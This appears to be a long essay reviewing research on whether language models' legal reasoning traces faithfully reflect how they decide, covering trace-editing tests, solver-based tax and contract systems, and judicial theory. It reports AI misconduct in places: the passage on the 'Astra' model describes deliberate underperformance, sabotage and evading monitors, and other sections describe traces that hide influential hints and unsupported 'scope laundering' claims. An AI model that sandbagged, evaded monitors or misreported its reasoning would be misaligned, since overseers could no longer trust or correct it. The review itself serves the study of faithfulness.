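The commitment step is sentence 3, before the trace covers the rent. Sentence 4 could still have affected the verdict, because the commitment step is identified from the finished trace. If sentence 4 had been "The tenant owes two months' rent", the label might have changed to "No", and the commitment step would then have come later. Testing this would require editing sentence 4.

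On the European cases, no model committed to a verdict before it first named the article. This result is little evidence of faithfulness. It was almost inevitable, because the models named the article in their first sentence and the first reading came at the end of that sentence.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore also checked whether models named the authority again at or after the commitment step. On the first pair of articles, between 20.0% and 70.0% of traces did so. Naming the authority again was not associated with changing the verdict. On SCOTUS, Llama-3.3-70B changed its verdict most often but named the issue area again in only 10.0% of traces. Since a model can use an authority without repeating its name, the measure is weak evidence of what happens inside the model. Sadhu and colleagues hypothesize that models may name the authority as a formality and then decide from the facts.

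The reading of the internal commitment is also uncertain. *Cited but Not Consulted* describes a study by Li and colleagues of nine models on seven general benchmarks, in which the internal commitment matched the explicit answer at only 61.9% of steps. In the European cases, switching the correction for keyword frequency on or off moved the commitment step in 8 of 30 traces.

### Reports of what mattered

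Another way to test an explanation is to change the facts of a case and see whether the model changes its account of what mattered. FACET, a 2026 working paper by Venkateshwar Reddy Jambula, does this with US tort cases. According to *Cited but Not Consulted*, the models updated their accounts for moderately canonical factors but not for highly canonical ones. One possible reason is that models credit textbook factors, such as those in negligence, whether or not those factors decide the particular case. In the deposit dispute, such a model would always list the missed deadline as a reason, even when something else had produced the verdict.

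*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives definitions for two ways in which such a report can be wrong. An omission occurs when a piece of information influenced the answer but the model doesn't list it. A false attribution occurs when the model lists information that had no influence. The balanced accuracy of the reports is

$$\text{BA}=1-\tfrac12(\text{omission rate}+\text{false-attribution rate})$$

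A legal model that always cites every document in the file never omits one, so a measure that counts only omissions would give it a perfect score. But its false-attribution rate is 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B which of several documents would change its decision most if removed. They then removed the documents one at a time and found that the model had picked the right one on only 26% of 200 questions. A lawyer who asks a model which precedent mattered most is asking much the same question.

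Such reports can also be accurate. In one example from *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3.6-Plus answered a factual question from ten paragraphs and correctly identified the two that its answer depended on. In another example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was told that Helen had done badly on the maths questions in an interview and John had done well, and it answered that John was good at maths. The answer depended on gender, qualifications and framing, but its report gave no importance to gender or qualifications.

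In cases like the second example, auditors who concentrate on the factors that a legal model rates as important may never check one that it rates at zero. The proposed remedy is to give every factor a minimum chance of being checked. In the deposit dispute, this means changing the tenant's name in some of the tests even though it appears in none of the traces.

### What reasoning models leave out

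Most of the general evidence comes from tests in which a model answers the same multiple-choice question twice, once with an added hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the hint changes the answer, the trace should mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training type and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Hints that appealed to the user's opinion were among the least often acknowledged, at 53.9%. The legal equivalent would be a partner who asks about the deposit and mentions that she expects the landlord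 to win.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Results for a single model vary even more. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39% of hints in Chen and colleagues' test and 59% in one by Chua and Evans. On a set of logic puzzles, it mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. None of these figures can serve as a model's faithfulness rate or predict how often a legal trace would leave out a decisive fact.

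Young also used a keyword count to compare full traces with final replies, and found that about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of replies. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their replies. A simpler explanation is that replies are shorter and leave out most of the trace. Either way, a client who sees only the reply is much less likely to learn about the hint.

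Hint tests and edit tests detect different failures. A trace can affect the verdict through its findings on the rent and the dates even if it omits the partner's remark. A trace that includes every influence can still have no effect on the verdict. A legal trace would need to pass both kinds of test before a reader could rely on it as a complete account.

### Whether a trace has to be complete

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is not a sufficient explanation unless someone has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful trace. Each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, and the trace must include every critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound by the standards of its field, such as logic or law, though they do not strictly require this. Soundness is closer to legal correctness than to faithfulness.

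They attribute the problem to how transformers work. A model can reach an answer through several internal routes at once, but its trace describes only one. If an edit blocks that route, another may still produce the same answer. In the deposit dispute, a model might compare the dates and also recognise a familiar type of case that tenants usually win. The trace would contain only the dates, and removing them might not change the verdict.

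Barez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument depended on traces being faithful. This was true of 3 of the 13 law and finance papers, too small a sample for a reliable percentage. Their legal examples include syllogism prompts and prompts that break rules into logical expressions, like those described earlier.

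METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a more favourable view of traces. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR compares a trace to a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning. A scratchpad can be useful evidence even if it doesn't record every influence on the answer.

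A commenter on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* makes the related argument that hint tests mostly cover reasoning that never needed a trace, because a model can pick up an easy hint without writing anything down. On harder problems, the commenter adds, the model may have to write out intermediate results in order to use them. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues showed that the question can affect the answer by a route outside the trace, but not how much of the answer passes through the trace on other tasks.

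The deposit dispute is so easy that a model can probably solve it without written steps. Suppose instead that the tenant made 40 irregular payments over three years, some late and some towards a loan from the landlord. To decide whether she owes rent, the model has to keep a running balance. If it writes down the balance after every payment, editing one of those balances is likely to affect the verdict. Somov and colleagues' results partly support this, since the strongest models followed edits best on RiceChem, where the answer requires adding up the rubric.

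A first test is to compare accuracy with and without the trace. On AVeriTeC, models averaged 82% without any intermediate structure, so it isn't surprising that their verdicts often didn't depend on one when it was present. But a drop in accuracy without the trace wouldn't prove that its words matter. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens improved performance, apparently because they allowed the model to do more computation. The tester still has to change the written balance after one payment and see whether the verdict changes to match.

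How much a model can work out without writing it down may also change as models develop. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

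OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than Sol, and that it found no sign of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary text. OpenAI suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the view that traces are most informative on hard problems.

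Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes some safety researchers' concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before writing a token. The researchers worried less about Astra's own traces than about those of later models, if other companies adopted the technique and took it further. A later model of this kind might keep the tenant's running balance entirely in its hidden states.

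OpenAI's tests show that traces can become less informative from one model to the next, so a law firm that has tested its system with edited traces would need to repeat those tests when the supplier replaces the model. OpenAI's tests concern sabotage and evasion, so they don't measure how often a legal verdict departs from its written reasons.

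## Reasoning translated into formal rules that a solver runs

In the symbolic sketch of the deposit dispute, the language model draws the conclusion and can do so without using the formula it wrote. A solver is a separate program that draws the conclusion instead.

### From a statute to a proof

A system of this kind works in four steps.

1. A language model, or a person, translates the statute into formal rules.
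2. A language model translates the facts into predicates, which are statements in a fixed form, such as `owes_rent(flat)`.
3. The solver derives the result and records each step.
4. A language model puts the derivation into words.

Many legal systems use Prolog, a programming language for rules and facts. In Prolog, the deposit dispute might look like this:

```
overdue(T) :- ended(T), days_since_end(T, D), D > 30, \+ owes_rent(T).
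ended(flat).
days_since_end(flat, 45).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", the commas between conditions mean "and", and `\+` means "not". The first line is the deposit rule for a tenancy T that ended D days ago, and the other two lines are the facts.

To answer the query `overdue(flat)`, Prolog works backwards from the conclusion. It finds a rule that could establish that conclusion and checks the rule's conditions one by one. The tenancy has ended, 45 days have passed, and 45 is more than 30. Prolog then looks for `owes_rent(flat)`, finds nothing and treats the statement as false. This satisfies the last condition, so Prolog returns "true".

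This treatment of missing facts is convenient but risky. If the translating model overlooks two months of arrears in the bank statements, the tenant wins, because the program is identical to one for a tenant who had paid.

SMT solvers such as Z3 treat missing facts differently. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".) They take a set of constraints on numbers and truth values and search for a situation that satisfies all of them. If one exists, the set is satisfiable. To find out whether a conclusion $C$ follows from premises $P$, a program runs two searches:

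- If $P \land \lnot C$ is unsatisfiable, $C$ follows from $P$.
- If $P \land C$ is unsatisfiable, $P$ rules $C$ out.
- If both are satisfiable, $P$ leaves $C$ open.

If the premises include "the tenant owes no rent", Z3 finds no situation in which the premises are true and the deposit isn't overdue, so it follows that the deposit is overdue. If the premises don't mention rent, Z3 can construct one situation in which the tenant owes rent and another in which the tenant doesn't, so the premises don't settle whether the deposit is overdue. Prolog would conclude from those same premises that it is.

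### A valid proof of the wrong result

Now suppose that the tenant owes a month's rent and that the translation of the statute leaves out the exception for unpaid rent:

```
overdue(T) :- ended(T), days_since_end(T, D), D > 30.
ended(flat).
days_since_end(flat, 45).
owes_rent(flat).
```

Prolog again returns "true", with a proof that the tenancy ended, 45 days have passed and 45 is more than 30. Every step is valid, but the conclusion is legally wrong because the arrears release the landlord. The last fact records the arrears correctly, but no rule uses it.

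If the translation leaves out an exception in the statute, the proof still faithfully reports how the solver reached its answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) gives this faithfulness as a reason to prefer a solver for tax advice. But the proof doesn't show whether the rules match the statute. A lawyer who compares the faulty rule with the statute will soon find the missing exception, but one who reads only the proof may not.

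A counterfactual test also exposes the error, because deleting `owes_rent(flat)` should change the verdict but doesn't. With an ordinary reasoning trace, that result could mean the model ignored its own findings, but here it can only mean the rule is wrong.

A translating model that sees the question could also decide the verdict itself and write only `overdue(flat).`, which Prolog would then prove in one step. A system can prevent this by fixing the rules in advance and accepting only basic facts from the model, though the model could still select facts that favour one side.

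### Tax law as a test case

Much of the research uses tax law, where rules are detailed and answers are numbers. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) introduced SARA, which contains nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. In 276 cases the question is whether a section applies, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes. The researchers edited the sections to remove ambiguity and translated the rules and cases into Prolog by hand. Running one Prolog query per case then gives the correct answer, so a system that uses these rules and gets a case wrong has failed to translate the facts correctly.

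Jurayj and colleagues tested language models on the 100 calculations in three ways. The models calculated the tax directly, wrote a Prolog program containing both rules and facts, or translated only the facts for use with the hand-written rules. In the last condition, they also saw the five most similar cases with their Prolog translations. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar, and a program that failed to run within ten seconds counted as no answer.

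| Model | Direct: right / wrong | Own rules: right / wrong / none | Hand-written rules: right / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

When DeepSeek-V3 wrote its own rules, 54 programs ran and 43 of them gave the wrong amount, each with a valid derivation. Hand-written rules and solved examples helped every model, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 most. With both, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did much worse than V3. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that long reasoning interferes with the simpler task of imitating the example translations.

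Solving each case a second way can filter out errors. When the system accepted an answer from GPT-4.1 only if its direct calculation matched the output of its program with the hand-written rules, it got 47 cases right and none wrong, and left 53 for a professional. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Jurayj and colleagues counted $270 for every case passed to a professional, the full amount of any overpayment, and a 20% penalty on large underpayments. By this measure, GPT-5 with the hand-written rules cost $15.78 per return, well below the $270 that an average American spends on filing.

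SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its cases in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for this by asking models to pick the original wording of a case from a set of close paraphrases. They also built new test sets by changing numbers in the rules and cases, and ran the altered Prolog programs to get the new answers. They conclude that memorisation had partly inflated the models' scores and that systems with a solver performed better after the changes. The comparison favours the solver, however, because it received the altered rules already translated into Prolog, whereas a real amendment would have to be translated first.

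In Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, language models write the rules too, but only once. In the first stage of the system, SOLAR, several model instances extract concepts and rules from the statute, check them for consistency, and write a Python program that calculates the tax. Then, for each case, a model expresses the facts in the fixed vocabulary, an SMT solver applies the rules, and the program calculates the amount.

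In one example, Alice's husband Bob died on 1 January 2017, and in 2019 she keeps a home for their son. The solver derives that Alice is a surviving spouse from the predicates for a deceased spouse and a household with a dependent. This status lets her use the tax rates for married couples filing jointly. On an income of $236,422, with a deduction of $24,000, she owes about $62,000, which matches the expected answer. However, the derivation as described doesn't use the date of Bob's death. US law limits this status to the two tax years after the year of death, but the same two predicates would still make Alice a surviving spouse in 2019 if Bob had died in 2010.

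On 96 SARA calculations, SOLAR raised the average accuracy of models without built-in reasoning to 76.4%. These models averaged 18.8% when they answered directly and 58.3% when they wrote Python code for each case. The gain over Python varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 22.5% to 82.3%, but GPT-4.1 mini rose only from 86.3% to 86.5%. The two reasoning models did worse with SOLAR, averaging 82.3% compared with about 95% with Python.

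The scoring for these results was also more lenient than Jurayj and colleagues', because an answer within 10% of the right amount counted as correct. For Alice, anything from about $56,000 to $68,000 would pass. Sadowski and Chudziak evaluated only the second stage, using one set of rules that OpenAI's o1 had written, so the results don't show how reliably models can translate a statute.

The most basic errors came from gaps in the vocabulary. One taxpayer had four itemised deductions totalling $9,582, but SOLAR had no predicate for them, so the translating model left them out and the system overestimated the tax. A concept bottleneck with an incomplete list of concepts fails in the same way. In other cases, the model recorded that a couple filed jointly but not who was married to whom, so the program couldn't combine their incomes.

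Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, translate tax forms and their official instructions instead of statutes. Each box on a form becomes a small function in Lean, a formal language, and the whole program has over 10,000 lines. One function limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For most taxpayers, the limit is $40,000, minus 30% of any income above $500,000, but never less than $10,000. At an income of $550,000, the limit is $25,000. The system runs the program on solved tax returns, and a language model rewrites any function whose output is wrong.

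They then tested the finished program on separate returns written by accountants. GPT-6 got 38% of returns completely right by direct calculation and 66% with web search. Programs it wrote in a single pass got 95%, and 100% after repair. Ordinary debugging, without the box-by-box comparison, also reached 100%, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it did better than Han and colleagues' method (95% against 85%). The box-by-box method had a large advantage only with GPT-5.5, so for most models the improvement came mainly from writing a program and testing it.

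The scores may not be strictly comparable. The paper describes 51 test returns, but the percentages for direct calculation seem to be out of 50 and those for the programs out of 40. Han and colleagues acknowledge that matching a finite set of returns doesn't prove that a program is correct for every taxpayer. The tax authority has already done much of the legal interpretation by turning the statute into instructions for each box.

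### Contracts translated once

The graph-based system in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, from the company Delos AI, handles commercial contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the graph of conditions, price brackets and formulas. Automated tests check the graph for errors, and a legal engineer has to approve it. After that, a small model only has to select the relevant clause and supply the facts of each transaction to the program that calculates the result.

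The developers tested the system on four real contracts with 100 synthetic transactions each. Lawyers and other experts interpreted the contracts, and a separately written program supplied the correct answers.

| System | All four contracts | Logistics contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 82.8% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.5% | 30% |
| Translated contract | 99.5% | 98% |

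The logistics contract has 76 possible branches and price brackets. The language models rarely got the arithmetic wrong. Most of their errors came from applying a correct calculation to the wrong category, such as charging the rate for lighter shipments on a heavier one. There were two errors with the translated contract, both made by the small model, which chose the wrong clause once and left out facts once.

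The 99.5% figure measures how well the system applies a contract after people have checked the translation. The developers give no error rate for Claude's first version. They warn that a misread clause will produce the same mistake in every transaction until someone corrects it, whereas an ordinary language model might misread the clause only some of the time. The repeated error does more damage, but it is easier to find and takes only one correction.

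### Criminal cases and the L4L system

Criminal law leaves more to interpretation than a price schedule. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, a system that applies the Z3 solver to Chinese criminal cases. Language models translate each article of the criminal code into constraints on the actor, the action, the conditions and the penalty. The system tests these constraints on decided cases and revises them when the results differ too much from the real outcomes.

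Two model instances extract the facts of a new case, one instructed to seek a conviction and the other an acquittal. A third turns both versions of the facts into constraints, and the Z3 solver checks which articles and clauses fit. A "judge" model then writes the verdict and proposes a sentence.

In Chen and colleagues' main example, a man sells MDMA. The case summary gives the weight as 10 grams, but both sets of extracted facts give 6 grams, and Z3 uses 6. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may be a slip in the write-up. Both weights are under the 20-gram threshold for a heavier penalty, so the result is the same. But if the real weight had been 24 grams and the extracted facts still gave 6, Z3 would have validly derived a sentence that was too light.

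L4L selects a clause if it is satisfiable together with the facts. This shows only that the facts don't rule the clause out, not that they establish it. If the file has no information on whether a drug dealer was armed, a clause on armed trafficking is satisfiable, and L4L could select it because it tries the most severe clauses first. L4L's default values for missing facts may prevent this, but the result then depends on whether the defaults place the burden of proof correctly.

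When the constraints conflict, Z3 identifies the conflicting ones and a language model revises them until they are consistent. This can correct a mistake in the extracted facts, but it can also remove a correct fact, because the constraints only need to be consistent for the process to continue.

L4L runs on GPT-5.2, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-5.2 alone. On the articles that define particular offences, L4L's F1 scores were 79.0 and 78.1 on the two datasets, compared with 75.5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.2. The gains were larger on general provisions, such as those on surrender and repeat offending, where L4L scored 39.1 and 45.5, compared with 31.1 and 39.1. Chen and colleagues also changed legally important facts and measured the share of affected statutes that each system identified. L4L identified 62.6% and GPT-5.2 identified 59.6%. Most of the remaining errors came from extracting the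 facts.

Removing the formal reasoning lowered the F1 score for particular offences from 79.0 to 61.0. GPT-5.2 alone scored 75.5, so this drop overstates the solver's contribution, and the rest of the pipeline evidently works badly without the formal reasoning.

The solver doesn't set the final sentence either. Z3 supplies a range of penalties, and the judge model chooses the sentence and is supposed to stay within the solver's findings. It did so in 94.6% of cases on one dataset and 97.2% on the other. In the remaining cases, the derivation doesn't support the sentence.

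### Models that imitate a solver

A language model can also read the formulas itself and report what a solver would conclude. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with running a solver on ContractNLI, the collection of non-disclosure agreements used in the authority-swap experiments.

They first had to relabel part of the data, because the original labels reflect how a lawyer would read a contract, not strict logic. For example, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. A lawyer might well conclude that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this requires the extra assumption that the agreement states the purpose. The correct label under the strict definition is therefore "neutral".

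Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels (a kappa of 0.63), and a logician settled the disagreements. Relabelling changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neutral". Wang and colleagues then added slightly altered examples that made the missing assumption explicit, for a total of 610.

Each of five models translated the contract clause and the proposed conclusion into logic and wrote a program for Z3. The table compares three ways of getting an answer. Answering "neutral" every time would score 48%.

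| Model | Plain classification | Model reasons over the formulas | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

All five models scored higher when they reasoned over the formulas themselves than when Z3 did. But their own reasoning over the formulas beat plain classification in only three of the five, so the paper's claim that formal structure improves accuracy is too general. Broken programs explain some of Z3's low scores. Even after three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs were unusable. Excluding those, its accuracy with Z3 would be about 59%, still below the 64.2% it reached with its own reasoning.

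Wang and colleagues then looked at cases where the model's answer differed from the solver's. They call it scope laundering when a model presents a classification as the result of formal reasoning but running the formulas gives a different result. Typically, the model's answer is that a conclusion follows or is contradicted, but Z3 returns "neutral". In the example about purposes, it would be scope laundering if the model classified the conclusion as proved although its formulas did not include the premise that the agreement defines the purpose. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6%.

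"Laundering" suggests an intention to deceive, which the experiment doesn't show. The paper doesn't describe giving the models access to Z3 in this condition, so they may have just predicted its output badly. Either way, the formulas the reader sees don't support the answer.

A language model can be more accurate than the solver because it can make up for a bad translation. If the formal rule lacks the exception for unpaid rent, and 20 of the tenants in 100 deposit disputes owe rent, the solver would get those 20 wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. A language model that also learned the original statute in training might get 15 of the 20 right, for an accuracy of 95%. In those 15 cases, the model's verdict would contradict the displayed rule.

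The higher score measures whether the answers are correct, but faithfulness requires that they agree with the displayed derivation. The model's correct answers would also hide the faulty rule, whereas the solver's errors would reveal it. The model is better for a user who wants only the answer, but worse for one who has to defend the reasons.

In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, depending on the model, Z3 correctly found that a conclusion followed or was contradicted, but the model missed it. Wang and colleagues attribute these errors to constraints that are only implicit in the formulas.

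The exact numbers need caution because some of them conflict. The paper says its annotators relabelled 400 examples, but its table of new labels adds up to 500. Claude's errors with Z3 come to 12.0% in one table and 25.5% in another. All five models tend to contradict the solver, so that finding probably doesn't depend on these discrepancies.

### What the law leaves unsaid

Better translation can't solve every problem that Wang and colleagues found, because contracts and statutes leave a lot unstated. For example, lawyers assume that a contractual duty doesn't require anyone to break the law, but a solver applies this assumption only if someone writes it as a rule. Language models that supply such assumptions may invent some. One model translated a clause on returning documents and added rules about permissions and duties that survive the contract, none of which were in the text.

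Wang and colleagues propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an open question, and asking a lawyer to accept or reject them. If the file on the deposit dispute doesn't mention rent, the system would prompt the lawyer to say whether the tenant owes any. This seems a good division of work, since the lawyer answers one specific question instead of checking the whole translation.

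Open-textured terms such as "reasonable" are harder to handle this way. Someone still has to decide whether a cleaning charge is reasonable, as with a concept bottleneck, and the proof then makes the verdict look more certain than the judgment it rests on. Neither L4L nor the contract system handles such standards, as their developers acknowledge.

Conflicting rules cause a different problem. Suppose that under one statute the deposit is overdue after 30 days, but under another it isn't overdue while an insurance claim is pending. If both apply, no situation satisfies the premises. They remain unsatisfiable whatever statement is added, so by Z3's test every conclusion follows, including that the tenant owns the building. Wang and colleagues' programs therefore check the premises for contradictions first. This check detects the conflict, but deciding which statute prevails requires another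 rule.

Defeasible logics provide such rules, which hold unless something overrides them, and priorities determine which rule prevails. *OpenExempt* (2026) notes that Catala, a programming language for law, is based on one such logic, prioritised default logic. The deposit rule would be the default, and unpaid rent would be an exception with higher priority. The landlord's agreement to postpone the rent could be an exception to that exception. Statutes often have this structure, so a lawyer can compare the program with the statute one provision at a time.

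Priorities still have to be correct. Some of SOLAR's errors arose because a taxpayer qualified for several filing statuses and the program applied them in the wrong order. A defeasible logic also can't supply an exception that the translator missed. According to *Closing the Loop*, GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala for French tax law 88.8% of the time, but the deposit rule would count as valid even without its exception.

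*Closing the Loop* proposes checking translations against general requirements, for example by having a solver search for any input that makes the tax negative. For the deposit rule, the requirement could be that no deposit is overdue while the tenant owes rent. Given the faulty rule, the solver would return a case with 45 days and unpaid rent. But someone who thinks of this requirement already knows about the exception. Another method is to translate the statute twice and have the solver look for a case where the two versions disagree. This doesn't require knowing about the exception, but it fails if both translations omit it.

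Testing rules against decided cases can expose errors that nobody anticipated, provided the cases include the relevant facts. If no tenant in the test cases owed rent, the faulty deposit rule would pass every test. Outcomes can also mislead a system that revises its rules to match them. A court may have excused a landlord for reasons that its judgment barely mentions, and the system could then encode that exception as law.

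Human review is most practical when many cases share the same rules. A lawyer can check one deposit rule carefully, and a landlords' association can then use it in thousands of disputes until the law changes. But the facts are new in each case. A freight company already stores weights and dates as numbers, while a court receives letters, bank statements and testimony. Even with a perfect rule, someone must still check whether a tenant owes rent, which may depend on whether a payment marked "loan" was really for rent.

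## Whether a legal explanation must report how the model decided

It may seem unfair to require a model's explanation to be faithful as well as sound, since courts routinely accept soundly argued judgments that leave out part of how the judge decided. For example, a judge who has to decide whether a payment marked "loan" was really rent may form a view as soon as she hears the tenant speak. Her written judgment will discuss the bank statements and the lease, but will probably omit that first impression.

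### Discovery and justification

Legal theorists have a name for each side of this gap. Discovery is how a judge actually reaches a decision, including her motives and prejudices, and justification is the public case for accepting it. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, credits Richard Wasserstrom with using the distinction to settle an older quarrel. Formalists held that judges deduce their decisions from rules. The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s replied that judges follow their preferences and then look for legal grounds. In Wasserstrom's view, the formalists were studying justification and the realists discovery, so both could be right. (A legal scholar writing for the Institute for Advanced Study disputes the familiar history of the two camps, but the distinction doesn't depend on it.)

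Silveira reads the philosopher Joseph Raz as separating the two even more sharply. For Raz, it matters only that an action conforms to the reasons for it, even if the person acted by chance, so an order to return the deposit after 45 days is correct even if the judge decided by tossing a coin.

Bruce Anderson, whose work Silveira builds on, objects that reaching a decision and justifying it can't be separated so sharply, because testing a tentative decision also produces new insights. A judge who leans towards the tenant may change her mind while writing if she finds no answer to the evidence of arrears. Her justification has then helped to produce the decision. Editing a model's reasoning trace similarly tests whether the written reasons contributed to the verdict.

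### The case for a sound argument alone

Esposito (2021), in *Transparency versus explanation*, argues that people need explanations of a machine's decisions, not of its inner processes. People explain their own decisions by restating them in terms that make sense to the listener, without disclosing their thoughts or what their neurons did. Esposito cites Canale and Tuzet for the view that a court's reasons set out legal grounds and are not a psychological account. A model could also give legal grounds for its decision, even if its inner processes are opaque.

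*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) summarises a related argument that Zerilli and colleagues made in 2019. Upbringing and mood influence judges, but judgments don't mention them, and the losing party contests the reasons the judge does give. Requiring more of a machine would therefore be a double standard.

A causal account can also be useless in a legal argument. A landlord can dispute a finding that his deadline passed on 31 March, but learning that one attention head gave "45 days" a weight of 0.42 gives him no legal claim to contest. The research project COHUBICOL makes this point about causal and probabilistic explanations in general, but accepts that transparency may still be necessary.

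Esposito worries that machine explanations are too precise. Lawyers contest a decision by offering another reasonable interpretation of the rule or the facts, so they need reasons that leave room for one. A list of formal steps can contain an error, but it offers no interpretation to challenge. This objection fits a solver's proof quite well, but it fits today's language models less well because they readily write vague and persuasive prose. Esposito also argues that it makes no sense to ask what an algorithm meant, which has some force even for language models. A lawyer can ask a model what it meant by "reasonable", but the reply is new text that may have nothing to do with the original decision.

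### What a judge's reasons commit her to

The comparison with judges leaves out how a judge's stated reasons are used after the judgment. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, require every step of a judicial decision to be justifiable and open to control, so that the parties, the appeal courts and the public can scrutinise it. Suppose a judge orders the return of a deposit "because 30 days have passed and the tenant owes no rent". She later hears a similar case in which the tenant does owe rent, and the landlord's lawyer quotes her earlier judgment. She can follow it, explain why the new case is different, or risk reversal on appeal. Her stated reason now limits what she can do, even if something else led her to the first decision.

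A model's stated reason does not constrain its later decisions in this way. The model in the earlier example, which favours the tenant whenever the word "deposit" comes up, can write the same sentence as the judge without any change to its parameters. In the next case it finds for the tenant with arrears and produces another plausible argument. Nobody could have predicted this from the first explanation, because it left out the model's reliance on the word "deposit".

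A model's hidden grounds for a decision matter most where the law leaves room for judgment, because there is then a good argument for either side. Suppose a model decides 200 similar disputes over cleaning charges. It finds for 60 of the 100 tenants with local names and 40 of the 100 with foreign names. Each explanation rests on a real invoice and a defensible view of what is reasonable, so a reader who checks them one at a time will approve all 200. Someone has to swap the names and run the model again to find out whether they affected the decisions.

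The law pays some attention to how judges reach their decisions, although the charge of a double standard also assumes that it pays none. A court would set aside even a well-argued judgment on proof that the landlord bribed the judge, and a judge who owns shares in the landlord's company should not hear the case. Courts rely on such safeguards partly because nobody can make a judge decide the same case again with one fact changed. It is easy to run that test on a model, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that we could never get from a judge.

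Defenders of Esposito's position can reply that a human judge will normally adopt the model's argument as her own and then be bound by the reasons it gives. This reply is sound if she checks the draft and would have rejected a bad one. It is weaker for the cleaning charges, where she might have signed a draft for the other side just as readily. Whatever hidden factor tipped the model toward one side would then decide the case, and the decision would look like her own judgment because she signed it.

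### What fair procedure is for

Whether an unfaithful explanation wrongs a litigant depends partly on why she should get an explanation. Metikoš and Van Domselaar compare four possible reasons.

| Theory of fair procedure | Purpose of contesting a decision | Must the explanation be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Lower the total cost of errors and proceedings | Only if the benefit exceeds the cost |
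| Dworkinian | Protect the litigant's right to a correct decision | Yes, unless it makes decisions less accurate |
| Dignitarian | Let her take part as a rational person | No, reasons she can debate are enough |
| Relational | Treat her as an equal whose voice counts | No, but she must be able to understand it |

The utilitarian answer can be put in numbers. Let $c$ be the extra cost of a faithful explanation per case, $p$ the share of cases that the model gets wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that the parties catch, and $L$ the loss from an error that nobody catches. The expected cost per case is

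$$c+p(1-d)L$$

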